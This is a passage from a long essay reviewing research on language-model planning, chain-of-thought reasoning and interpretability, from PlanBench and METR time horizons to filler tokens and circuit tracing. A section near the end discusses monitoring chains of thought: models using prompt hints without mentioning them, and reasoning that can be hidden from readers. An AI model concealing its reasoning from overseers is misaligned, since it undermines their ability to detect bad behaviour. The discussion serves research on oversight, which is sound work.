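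When Koplow and colleagues let the models write and run code, the collapse disappeared, even for small models. A model then has to state the procedure only once, and the computer repeats it as often as needed. Shojaee and colleagues hold that such tools make a system more useful without improving its reasoning. That is reasonable if the aim is to test what the network can do by itself. But a model that writes a correct program for a random formula has still worked out a procedure, since it can't have retrieved the answer. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google, whose group had published results similar to Apple's, told Quanta that people want a system "to be able to apply an algorithm reliably", whatever one calls it. By that standard, a model with access to a computer does much better than the same model writing out every move.

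## Whether models can plan

In puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi, a model can follow a well-known method, and sometimes the prompt even supplies it. Planning means finding the steps as well as carrying them out. As AI researchers define it, a planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has *preconditions*, which must hold before anyone can take it, and *effects*, which change the state. Write $\gamma(s,a)$ for the state that results from taking action $a$ in state $s$. A sequence of actions $a_1,\dots,a_T$ is a valid plan if, from the starting state $s_0$, every step

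$$s_t=\gamma(s_{t-1},a_t)$$

is possible and the final state $s_T$ satisfies the goal. A program can check this by carrying out the actions in order, so nobody has to judge whether a plan looks sensible.

### Three blocks, with and without their names

The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time. Suppose block C sits on block A, and block B stands alone on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

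Working on the two halves of the goal separately goes wrong. If the hand takes C off A and puts A on B, it has to remove A again before it can move B onto C. If it puts B on C first, A ends up at the bottom of the pile. The shortest plan has six actions, which the table gives first with ordinary names and then with arbitrary ones:

| Step | Ordinary names | Arbitrary names |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C from A | brin k7 t2 |
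| 2 | put down C | voop k7 |
| 3 | pick up B | haff w9 |
| 4 | stack B on C | drell w9 k7 |
| 5 | pick up A | haff t2 |
| 6 | stack A on B | drell t2 w9 |

The renaming also applies to the rules. Normally, the hand can stack one block on another if it is holding the first and nothing is on top of the second. The renamed rule allows "drell x y" if x is *munt* and y is *sarn*, and afterwards y is no longer *sarn*.

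Every plan that works in one version works in the other, with the same number of steps. A *classical planner*, a conventional program that searches through possible actions, doesn't use the names' meanings, so renaming doesn't affect its results. A language model may get help from ordinary names, because plenty of text describes people taking things off a pile before moving what is underneath. Invented names such as "haff" and "drell" remove that help, so a model that still solves the renamed problem has to rely on structure alone, here the preconditions and effects of the actions.

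### PlanBench and its early results

In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues published PlanBench, a collection of planning tests. It includes Blocksworld problems with up to five blocks and a renamed version called Mystery Blocksworld. According to *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026), the group found that models often wrote plausible-looking plans that failed when a program checked them. Models failed nearly all the renamed problems, and some early models solved none.

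In follow-up work, chain-of-thought prompting helped in Blocksworld only when the prompt was tailored narrowly to the type of problem. Asking a model to criticise its own plans made the plans worse, whereas using an external checker improved them. All this fitted Kambhampati's hypothesis of approximate retrieval quite well, since the models seemed able to produce something that looked like a plan but unable to judge whether it would work.

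OpenAI released o1-preview, the first public version of its o1 reasoning model, in 2024. Valmeekam's group found that reasoning models did much better than their predecessors but remained unreliable on larger and renamed problems. When the group gave o1-preview some Blocksworld problems that have no solution, the model recognised only 27% of them as unsolvable.

PlanBench is now easy for some models, though apparently not for all. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* that Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems without tools, while GPT-5.4 solved 33%. GPT-5.4 averaged about 28% over four PlanBench tasks, yet the older and smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77%. GPT-5.4 may have answered with little or no extended reasoning, since it seems unlikely that OpenAI's models became so much worse at planning.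 The scores are also imprecise because a language model graded each plan by comparing it with a reference answer. When it graded the same results three times, GPT-5.4's Mystery Blocksworld score varied by six points.

In another condition, GPT-5.4 only had to translate the problem into PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems, and a classical planner then searched for a plan. With a few rounds of corrections, this method solved 100% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems. GPT-5.4 evidently understood the renamed rules well enough to formalize them, but had difficulty finding the plan itself.

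### Language models against classical planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they have since updated with models from 2026. They generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight *domains*, or sets of rules, from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. In one domain, Miconic, a lift takes passengers to their floors. In another, Childsnack, someone makes and serves sandwiches to children, some of whom have allergies. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, and some plans were more than 1,000 steps long.

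Each model received the rules and the problem in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. A standard program called VAL then checked the plan. Three classical planners worked on the same problems, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each. These are the numbers of problems solved, out of 360:

| System | Ordinary names | Arbitrary names |
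|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

DecStar and Scorpion Maidu had each won a track of the 2023 competition, so they are strong planners to compare against. The general claim that language models can't plan is no longer defensible. It described GPT-3.5 fairly, and even GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, solved few of these problems and none of the renamed ones.

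Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu is small and comes entirely from two domains. Gemini solved 36 more problems than the planner in Childsnack and Spanner combined, but 25 fewer across the other six domains. Corrêa and colleagues note that plans in Childsnack and Spanner consist largely of repeated patterns of actions. In Spanner, an agent collects spanners and tightens nuts. Gemini solved 15 problems in Sokoban, while the planner solved 22. In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes around a grid but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the goal unreachable. These results suggest that Gemini is better at finding a routine and repeating it than at searching through moves that might turn out badly, although eight domains are too few to be sure.

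The longest valid plan came from GPT-5, which solved a lift problem in 1,729 steps. If errors were independent and never corrected, a model would need about 99.96% accuracy per step to have even a 50% chance of completing that many steps without an error. A lift can deliver its passengers one after another, so this plan, like the River Crossing solution for 100 pairs, may have depended more on avoiding mistakes than on thinking ahead.

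### Recognising a problem without its names

Corrêa and colleagues searched the Gemini models' chains of thought, which Google lets users see, for signs that the models had seen the problems before. They found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often worked out which domain it was dealing with, even though every name was a random string. For example, it identified Sokoban from a grid and objects that an agent could push. It consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile (in which robots paint a pattern on floor tiles), Sokoban and Transport (delivering packages), but never the other four domains.

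This is a serious problem for the method, because a model that recognizes Blocksworld can use a strategy from its training data. Gemini often used a well-known one, which is to put every block on the table and build the towers from scratch.

However, renaming the problems lowered Gemini's results by similar amounts whether or not it recognised the domain. The number of solved problems fell from 104 to 97 in the four recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the other four. If recognition explained Gemini's success, it should have done much worse in the domains it didn't recognise. The largest loss in any domain was in Floortile, which it recognised. A model might recognise a domain without mentioning it in its chain of thought, and the unrecognised domains include the two repetitive ones where Gemini did best. But Corrêa and colleagues seem right that memory of the domain can't account for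 most of the result.

Kambhampati could answer that Gemini retrieves strategies by their abstract structure, and for Blocksworld he may be right. The model would still have to apply the strategy to a new arrangement of many blocks and get every step right. Gemini 3.1 Pro comes close to passing the test that Kambhampati proposed, GPT-4.1 fails it, and GPT-5 is somewhere in between.

Planning with language models takes far more computing than classical planning does. The classical planners ran on a single processor core and typically solved problems within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips, and Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the models used orders of magnitude more energy and time. Gemini also wrote much more when the names were arbitrary and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, which may explain some of its 14 additional failures.

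A planner is probably the better choice when a problem already has a formal description, because it is cheaper and never returns an invalid plan. Planners also remain clearly better at finding the shortest plan, though any valid plan counted here. The language model is more useful when the problem is described in an ordinary paragraph with many details missing.

### A larger drop in an older model

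*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, October 2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. The study took 40 small Blocksworld problems, each solvable in ten actions or fewer, and replaced the names in stages. The model's success rate fell from 67.5% with ordinary names to 62.5% with a quarter of them replaced, 47.5% with half, 37.5% with three quarters and 40% with all of them. The model always attempted a plan, but it wrote more malformed or impossible actions. The decline therefore wasn't due to refusals, unlike Claude Opus 4.6's decline on scrambled examination questions.

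With only 40 problems, the smaller steps mean little, but the overall fall from 27 solved problems to 16 is probably real. Debnath and colleagues attribute the fall to the vocabulary because each problem kept the same structure, and that seems correct for this model.

The model was Qwen 2.5-72B, which Alibaba released in 2024 without special training in long reasoning. Its instructions were to work through the states but return only the final actions, and it could write at most 2,048 tokens. Gemini's limit was 32 times as high. Keeping track of which block is *munt* and which is *sarn* is much easier when you can write it down, and Qwen had little opportunity to do so.

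Neither paper tests the other's models, so this explanation of the disagreement is an inference. The results for OpenAI's models support it: GPT-4.1, which also lacks reasoning training, solved none of the renamed problems, while GPT-5 solved 152. But reasoning training isn't the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-R1 had plenty of it and still solved 41% fewer problems when the names changed. Qwen's drop was about the same, although DeepSeek-R1's problems were much harder.

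The two papers are compatible because older models depended heavily on familiar names, while the best recent ones depend on them only a little. Debnath and colleagues open their paper by saying that language models perform poorly at classical planning, but they cite work from 2023 for this, and they tested only one model, which was already two years old.

### Plans that have to change

In all these puzzles, the model has all the relevant information before it starts. In practical work, people usually discover halfway through that something they relied on is false and have to revise the plan.

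Older models did badly when they acted one step at a time, even in a predictable setting. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave four models without reasoning training 50 planning problems in plain English. In one condition, the model wrote a complete plan in advance. In the other, it took one action at a time and could ask to see the current state at any point, but an impossible action ended the attempt. The best model, GPT-4o, solved 31 of the 40 solvable problems by planning in advance and only 16 by acting step by step. The rules can't explain the lower score, because GPT-4o could have written the whole plan first and then carried it out. The four models checked the current state before only 7% of their actions, and they recognised only 9% of the cases in which no plan could work.

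For current models, the main evidence on long tasks comes from the evaluator METR. It measures a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model is expected to complete half the time. The length refers to how long a skilled person needs, not how long the model runs. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, contractors with about five years' experience on average attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes an average of their successful times. It then runs the model several times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the probability of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

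$$P=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ measures how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the probability is one half. If $\beta$ were 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person 6.75 hours.

In March 2025, the best time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, on new and harder software tasks with checkable answers. The time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

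The exact number of hours is less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could become about 12 hours or 62. A tenfold increase in human time also isn't always equally difficult for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

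METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. Its typical example of a long task is repairing a complex program in which each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. No one could write out the complete plan for such a repair at the start. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

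Current models often get past many unexpected error messages, while a model that merely reproduced a plausible outline would get stuck at the first one. The puzzle results couldn't establish this ability to recover, which matters more in practice than whether a model can stack 477 blocks without a mistake.

However, METR's tasks can't separate structure from familiarity as neatly as Blocksworld can. The names in a program are meaningful, and the training data contain an enormous amount of software and discussion of how to fix it. A model can also run its program after every change, so it may succeed with little foresight by trying changes until the tests pass. We therefore can't tell from the success rate alone how far ahead it was planning.

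These horizons also don't automatically extend to work in which success is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard the institute expects of employees.

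These tests also mostly leave out other people. The blocks stay where the model puts them, and a broken program doesn't resist repair, but overseers would react to a model planning to deceive them.

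## Whether the written steps do the reasoning

Models plan much better when they can write at length before answering, and there is a good mathematical case that some problems require a model to write. That case would hold even if the words didn't mean what they seem to mean, and several experiments suggest that sometimes they don't, so reading the text may not reveal the model's reasoning.

### A ball under five cups

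A ball lies under the first of five cups in a row, and somebody swaps the cups two at a time. The numbers are positions in the row:

| Swap | Position of the ball |
|---|---|
| (start) | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 |
| 2 and 5 | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | 4 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 |
| 1 and 5 | 5 |

The order of the swaps matters. If the first and third were reversed, the ball would end up in position 3. Counting the swaps would be much easier to divide among several people, who could each count part of the list and then add their totals.

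Complexity theorists make this difference precise with circuits. A circuit has layers of simple gates, each of which takes any number of earlier values as inputs and outputs 1 or 0. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half its inputs are 1. The class TC0 contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, provided the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The circuit can therefore get wider as the input gets longer, but not deeper. Counting is in TC0 because the circuits can use majority gates.

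A forward pass also has a fixed number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, start from their earlier proof that a transformer with limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC0 if it answers immediately. Most theorists think the five-cup game lies outside TC0. If it didn't, fixed-depth circuits could do everything that circuits of slowly growing depth can do, which would be a great surprise. (With three or four cups, there are shortcuts that a shallow circuit can use.)

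Writing removes the limit. If the model writes down the ball's position after every swap, each forward pass only has to read the last position and apply the next swap. The game is an example of a *finite automaton*, a system with a limited number of states $q$ and a rule $\delta$ that gives the next state from the present one and the next symbol $\sigma$:

$$q_i=\delta(q_{i-1},\sigma_i)$$

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton if the number of tokens it writes grows in proportion to the input's length. More generally, it can simulate $t$ steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing $t$ tokens. If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, writing them adds little to what the transformer can compute. If the number can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers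 can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that computer scientists usually treat as efficiently solvable.

### What the theorems leave open

The proofs construct suitable weights for an idealised transformer, but they don't show that training would find those weights. They also concern inputs of unlimited length. A network could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds for $n$ swaps. Ten rounds are enough for 1,000 swaps, and large models have dozens of layers. The theory therefore doesn't rule out a model that solves every cup game of practical length without writing any steps.

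*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how many steps real networks can track without writing them down. The task was a close relative of the cup game, in which an object has 60 possible orientations and the network has to name its final orientation after a series of rotations. Small transformers trained from scratch to answer without written steps could track about 8 rotations with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. Four-layer networks that wrote down the orientation after every rotation were always right, even with 128 rotations.

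The team then described the task in words to Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose open model with 32 billion parameters. With its full chain of thought, it was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. With no chain, or with meaningless filler of the same length, it was never right more than 3% of the time. The team says these results match their theorems, but limited depth can't explain a failure at four rotations when a two-layer network can manage eight. Qwen has plenty of layers but evidently hadn't learned to do this task in them.

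Replacing the small networks' finished chains with filler similarly reduced accuracy to about 1.7%, the level of guessing, even on lists short enough for a four-layer network to handle in one pass. A network that has learned to read the answer from its written steps may never learn to find it without them. Experiments that erase a chain therefore measure how much a model depends on the written steps, which can be more than the problem requires.

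### Dots in place of words

Back in 2022, Wei and colleagues found that a row of dots was no substitute for written steps. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a transformer can learn to use the dots. Their main task was to decide whether a list contains three entries that add up to zero when only the last digit of each sum counts:

$$x_i+x_j+x_k\equiv 0 \pmod{10}$$

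The condition applies separately to each digit of the entries. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three entries qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10. The model had only 34 million parameters and four layers. On lists of 12 entries, it was right 66% of the time when it answered immediately, which is close to guessing, and 100% of the time when a row of dots came before the answer. The models without dots had five times as much training, so a lack of training doesn't explain their lower accuracy.

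A dot carries no information, but the network still computes a list of numbers at its position in every layer, which later tokens can use. For example, one dot can hold the sum of the first and second entries, and another the sum of the first and third. The network can compute all these sums at once because none depends on another. Dots therefore make the computation wider but not deeper, so a model with dots can still solve only problems in TC0, and the dots would not help it with a long enough cup game.

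The small model also needed half of its training examples to show the sums written out in a form that allowed this parallel method. When the examples contained only dots, the model was no more accurate than when it answered immediately. Training on written chains in which each step depended on the one before didn't teach it to use dots either, and most ordinary explanations are of this kind. Pfau and colleagues concluded that the models of the day were unlikely to benefit from dots, but that nothing in the design of transformers prevented it.

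Some large models have since begun to benefit from filler without any such training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) tested the open models DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, with a trillion. On short systems of equations, such as finding $3y-79$ when $x=51$ and $y=2x-21$, filler between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. The gains were smaller when a model had to recall two facts and add them, and DeepSeek's accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%. A large Qwen model hardly benefited from filler.

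Brauer and colleagues tested whether the filler dots do more than make the prompt look like one that calls for care. They took the numbers the network had computed at the dots for one question and substituted them for the numbers at the dots for another. The first question's answer then rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second. So the dots held information about the particular question, although a reader would have seen only dots.

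### Records of the wrong maze

Real chains of thought consist of sentences, and it is hard to say whether a loosely worded sentence is a correct step. Subbarao Kambhampati's group got round this by training models on a search procedure that a program can check. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, generated mazes on a grid of 30 by 30 cells and solved them with A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* always explores next the cell with the lowest value of

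$$f=g+h$$

where $g$ is the number of steps from the start and $h$ is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. The program recorded every cell it considered. The researchers then trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each followed by its search record and the solution.

For a second set of models, they shuffled the records, so that each maze came with the record of a search through some other maze. The solutions were still correct. One would expect this to ruin the training, but these are the percentages of new mazes that the models solved:

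| Mazes in training | Mazes in the test | Correct records | Swapped records |
|---|---|---|---|
| without loops | without loops | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| without loops | caves | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| random walls | random walls | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| random walls | caves | 62.1% | 95.4% |

A model trained only on solutions to the mazes without loops, with no records, solved 10% of such mazes. Writing something before the answer evidently helped a great deal, even when it was about the wrong maze. None of the swapped models' correct solutions came with a valid record.

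Even models trained on correct records sometimes wrote an invalid record before the right path. Reinforcement learning that based rewards only on the path made this more common in the model trained on random walls. Its accuracy rose from 56% to 89%, while the share of its correct solutions with a valid record fell from 81% to 43%. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces! (2025)*, a position paper about the same experiments, argues that this is unsurprising because the usual training of reasoning models ignores what the steps contain.

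The experiment shows that a transformer can depend on its written steps even when those steps describe something else. It is less clear why the swapped records helped. They were still correct records of real searches, so they may have taught the models which cells are neighbours and how paths run. At test time they may have worked much like dots.

Results from a 380-million-parameter maze solver also may not apply to a chatbot. A chatbot has learned from billions of sentences in which a statement like "so x = 4" usually follows from what comes before, and reinforcement learning starts from those habits. Valmeekam and colleagues did get broadly similar results when they trained Qwen3-8B, a model that had already learned from ordinary text, on the same kinds of maze records. They acknowledge that its unknown earlier training makes that result harder to interpret.

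### The mirage study

The same objection applies even more strongly to the letter-string experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who tested new lengths and formats as well as new combinations of operations. According to The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, adding or dropping characters to bring them closer to the usual length. Inserting a few meaningless tokens before the string also disrupted the written steps. The researchers called language models "sophisticated simulators of reasoning-like text".

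That is a fair description of the models they trained. But a network trained only on four-letter strings has no evidence that strings can have other lengths, whereas ordinary text contains words of many lengths and the same task in many formats. In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke objects to asking whether this is "really" reasoning. He thinks it would be more interesting to ask how accurately the chain reflects what happens inside the model.

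In the researchers' example from a large model, a version of Gemini worked out that 1776 was a leap year but then concluded that the United States was founded in a normal year. When the reporter tried the question in 2025, GPT-5's reasoning mode and Gemini 2.5 Pro both got it right.

Still, McCoy's group found traces of the dependence on familiar material in OpenAI's o1, so it isn't confined to toy models. The mirage study is probably right about the direction of the effect but gives little evidence of its size in a large model. The researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine in 2026, including Kambhampati, accepted that negative findings from smaller open models may not apply to the newest ones.

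### Steps that make no difference

For evidence about larger models, one can alter the chain of thought of a finished model and see whether the answer changes. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, did this with eleven open models that ranged from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. (This is a different Zhao.) They took the chain up to a given step, slightly changed the numbers in that step, and made the model answer at once. Then they compared the probability of its original final answer with and without the change. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered as well. The score of a step is the average of the two effects:

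$$\text{TTS}=\tfrac12\big(|p_1-p_0|+|q_1-q_0|\big)$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities with the original and the altered step when the earlier steps are intact, and $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the corresponding probabilities when the earlier steps aren't intact. If altering a step lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.7 with the earlier steps intact and from 0.3 to 0.2 without them intact, the step's score is 0.15. The team called a step *decorative* if it scored 0.005 or less, meaning that changing it moved the probability by at most half a percentage point on average.

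On a standard set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative by this measure. The figure was about 35% for the much larger Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some of the decorative steps were checks: a model might correctly verify an earlier result and then give the same answer it would have given without the check.

A step can score low and still contribute to the reasoning, so these results don't show that a third or more of the reasoning is fake. The model had to answer immediately after each altered step, so a step that sets up an equation early in the chain would score close to zero because the model couldn't yet reach the answer from there. Scores did tend to be higher towards the end. A step can also score low because another step repeats its result.

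Removing steps is a more direct test. When the researchers deleted the half of the steps with the lowest scores and asked for the answer again, accuracy barely fell. But the remaining half had been written with the deleted steps in view and may contain their results. The test shows that the model can state the answer without rereading those steps, which is less than showing that it could have found the answer without writing them. The best evidence that some steps are dispensable comes from further training. After Nemotron3-Nano-30B had practised on 300 shortened chains, its answers to competition problems averaged 488 tokens instead of 732, with accuracy unchanged at 88%. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but these figures amount to a third.)

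He and colleagues found a very different effect when they replaced the whole chains of four open reasoning models with filler and made the models answer immediately. Accuracy on a similar set of competition problems dropped by 52 to 60 percentage points, and Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 AIME. Shuffling the sentences lowered accuracy by at most 4.5 points. A finished chain usually states the answer somewhere, and the model only has to find it, so this small drop doesn't show that the order of the argument is unimportant.

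Their results with shortened chains support this explanation. With the first half of its chain, Qwen3-32B solved 33% of the AIME problems, and the answer already appeared in that half for 38% of them. With three quarters, the figures were 60% and 68%. The model seems to work out the answer while writing the chain, and the last forward pass does little more than copy it.

### Answers with no written steps

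Models can nevertheless combine some facts without writing anything. Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon, so a model that names the element whose atomic number is Tesla's age at death has to take two steps, or *hops*. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, built a set of such questions and made models answer immediately. He reports the results in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026):

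| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Claude and Gemini got their scores with filler, the numbers from 1 to 300. Without it, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

Greenblatt chose combinations that were unlikely to appear in the training text, such as asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year found by adding the atomic number of rubidium to 1900. This makes the scores hard to explain by memory of whole questions. The Gemini results are less certain than the others because Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini's reasoning. Greenblatt had to suppress it indirectly, and there is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without showing it.

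An earlier experiment, reported in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), gave a more pessimistic result. Researchers fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, so the models could not have memorized the combinations. Without writing out steps, the models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. So models can combine facts without written steps, but this seems to depend on how they learned the facts. Greenblatt found something similar when he put the facts in the prompt as tables. When he also repeated the problem several times, Claude Opus 4.5 made no mistakes on two-hop or three-hop questions and got more than 75% of four-hop questions right.

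In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would keep struggling to combine facts in this way. His test question for 2026 asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death, which is 92 + 76 = 168. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered correctly in all 128 attempts. Three hops are still far fewer than the hundreds of dependent steps in a long proof or a difficult bug fix, but the limit has risen since GPT-4.

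### Needing to write and telling the truth

Whether a model needs to write to solve a problem is a separate question from whether its writing accurately describes how it solved it, though people often treat the two as one. The maze models with swapped records, for example, depended on having something to write, yet what they wrote was about a different maze. Conversely, a model that writes "2 + 3 = 5" may be reporting its calculation accurately without having needed to write it down.

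If a task needs more dependent steps than a model can take internally, the model has to write down some of the intermediate results, and someone reading its chain of thought to check what it is doing has at least a chance of noticing them. On short tasks, the model may not write them down. Brauer and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers put a hint to the answer in the prompt. Reasoning models that used the hint often mentioned it less than 20% of the time. A model can use a hint in a single step, so it didn't need to write about it.

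If the text isn't reliably truthful, a harmless-looking chain is weak evidence that the computation behind it was harmless, and an alarming sentence may have had no effect on what the model did. Such a sentence is still worth investigating, since checking it usually takes little effort. Some researchers therefore think chains should let a reader detect bad behaviour, even if they leave out some of what the model computed. Brauer and colleagues attribute this view to Emmons and colleagues, who found that models struggle to hide what they are doing from a reader when the task requires the chain.

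Readers can verify more of a model's reasoning when it writes out each small step. In the cup game, anyone can check a list of positions line by line, because each follows from the one before and a single swap. If the model writes only that the ball is in position 5, the reader has to redo every swap to check the answer. He and colleagues point out that an automatic checker that reads the chain in one forward pass can likewise confirm small steps, but not a step that skips a long calculation.

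The numbers that the network computes may still contain what the text leaves out. Brauer and colleagues recovered the missing intermediate values from these numbers alone in 82–94% of cases, using another language model to interpret the numbers. Their tasks were simple and had known intermediate values, which made success easy to check.

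## What has been found inside the models

A model's answers don't show how it found them, because a rule and a set of shortcuts can produce the same answers. Li and Webb (2026) deliberately created this situation in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* by training small networks to complete patterns of arbitrary tokens. If we use ordinary words in place of the tokens, "lamp river lamp, moon door" continues with "moon" (the pattern ABA), and "lamp river river, moon door" continues with "door" (ABB).

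In one version of the training data, half the words appeared only as A and the other half only as B. A network could then complete the pattern without comparing words, by repeating the first word of the unfinished group if the third word was an A word and the second word otherwise. Networks trained on this data were nearly always right on new examples of the same kind. But when Li and Webb swapped the roles of the two halves, networks with a vocabulary of only 100 words failed, even though the swap left the pattern unchanged.

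This test worked because Li and Webb had written the training data and knew which shortcut to block. Nobody can do that for a commercial model, so some researchers study the network's internal computation instead, in a field called *mechanistic interpretability*.

### Tracing a computation and changing it

One fairly easy method is to train a *probe*, a small separate program that tries to read some fact from the numbers in one of the model's layers. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains that information, but the model may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might work out from the ripples what word the letters spelled, but the pond doesn't use that information. To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes as they predicted.

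Researchers also need to know what to change. Single neurons are a poor guide because most take part in many unrelated tasks. Anthropic's paper *Circuit Tracing* describes a method in which researchers train a substitute for the model's blocks of neurons. The substitute is made of units called *features*, each of which is active on few inputs and often corresponds to something people can name, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it". For a given prompt, the researchers draw an *attribution graph*, which maps how the active features strengthened or weakened one another as the model produced its output.

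The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers suppress or activate the same features in the original. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, using a substitute with 30 million features (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025).

### From Dallas to Austin

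Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have learned that "Dallas" and "capital" tend to go with "Austin".

The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated others that favour the names of capitals. Together these led to "Austin". There was also a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

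When Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that favour capitals, it gave an answer that wasn't a capital. Finally, they replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

A stored link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas and contained nothing about California. The model evidently has a place in its computation for the state, and the next step uses whatever is there. Replacing Texas with somewhere that isn't an American state sometimes required a much stronger intervention, so the step doesn't work equally well for every place. The direct route was also active, so Claude partly inferred the answer and partly recalled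 it.

### Starting from the end

Claude writes one token at a time, but it appears to consider possible rhymes before it starts a line of verse. Lindsey and colleagues asked it for a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and its second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line.

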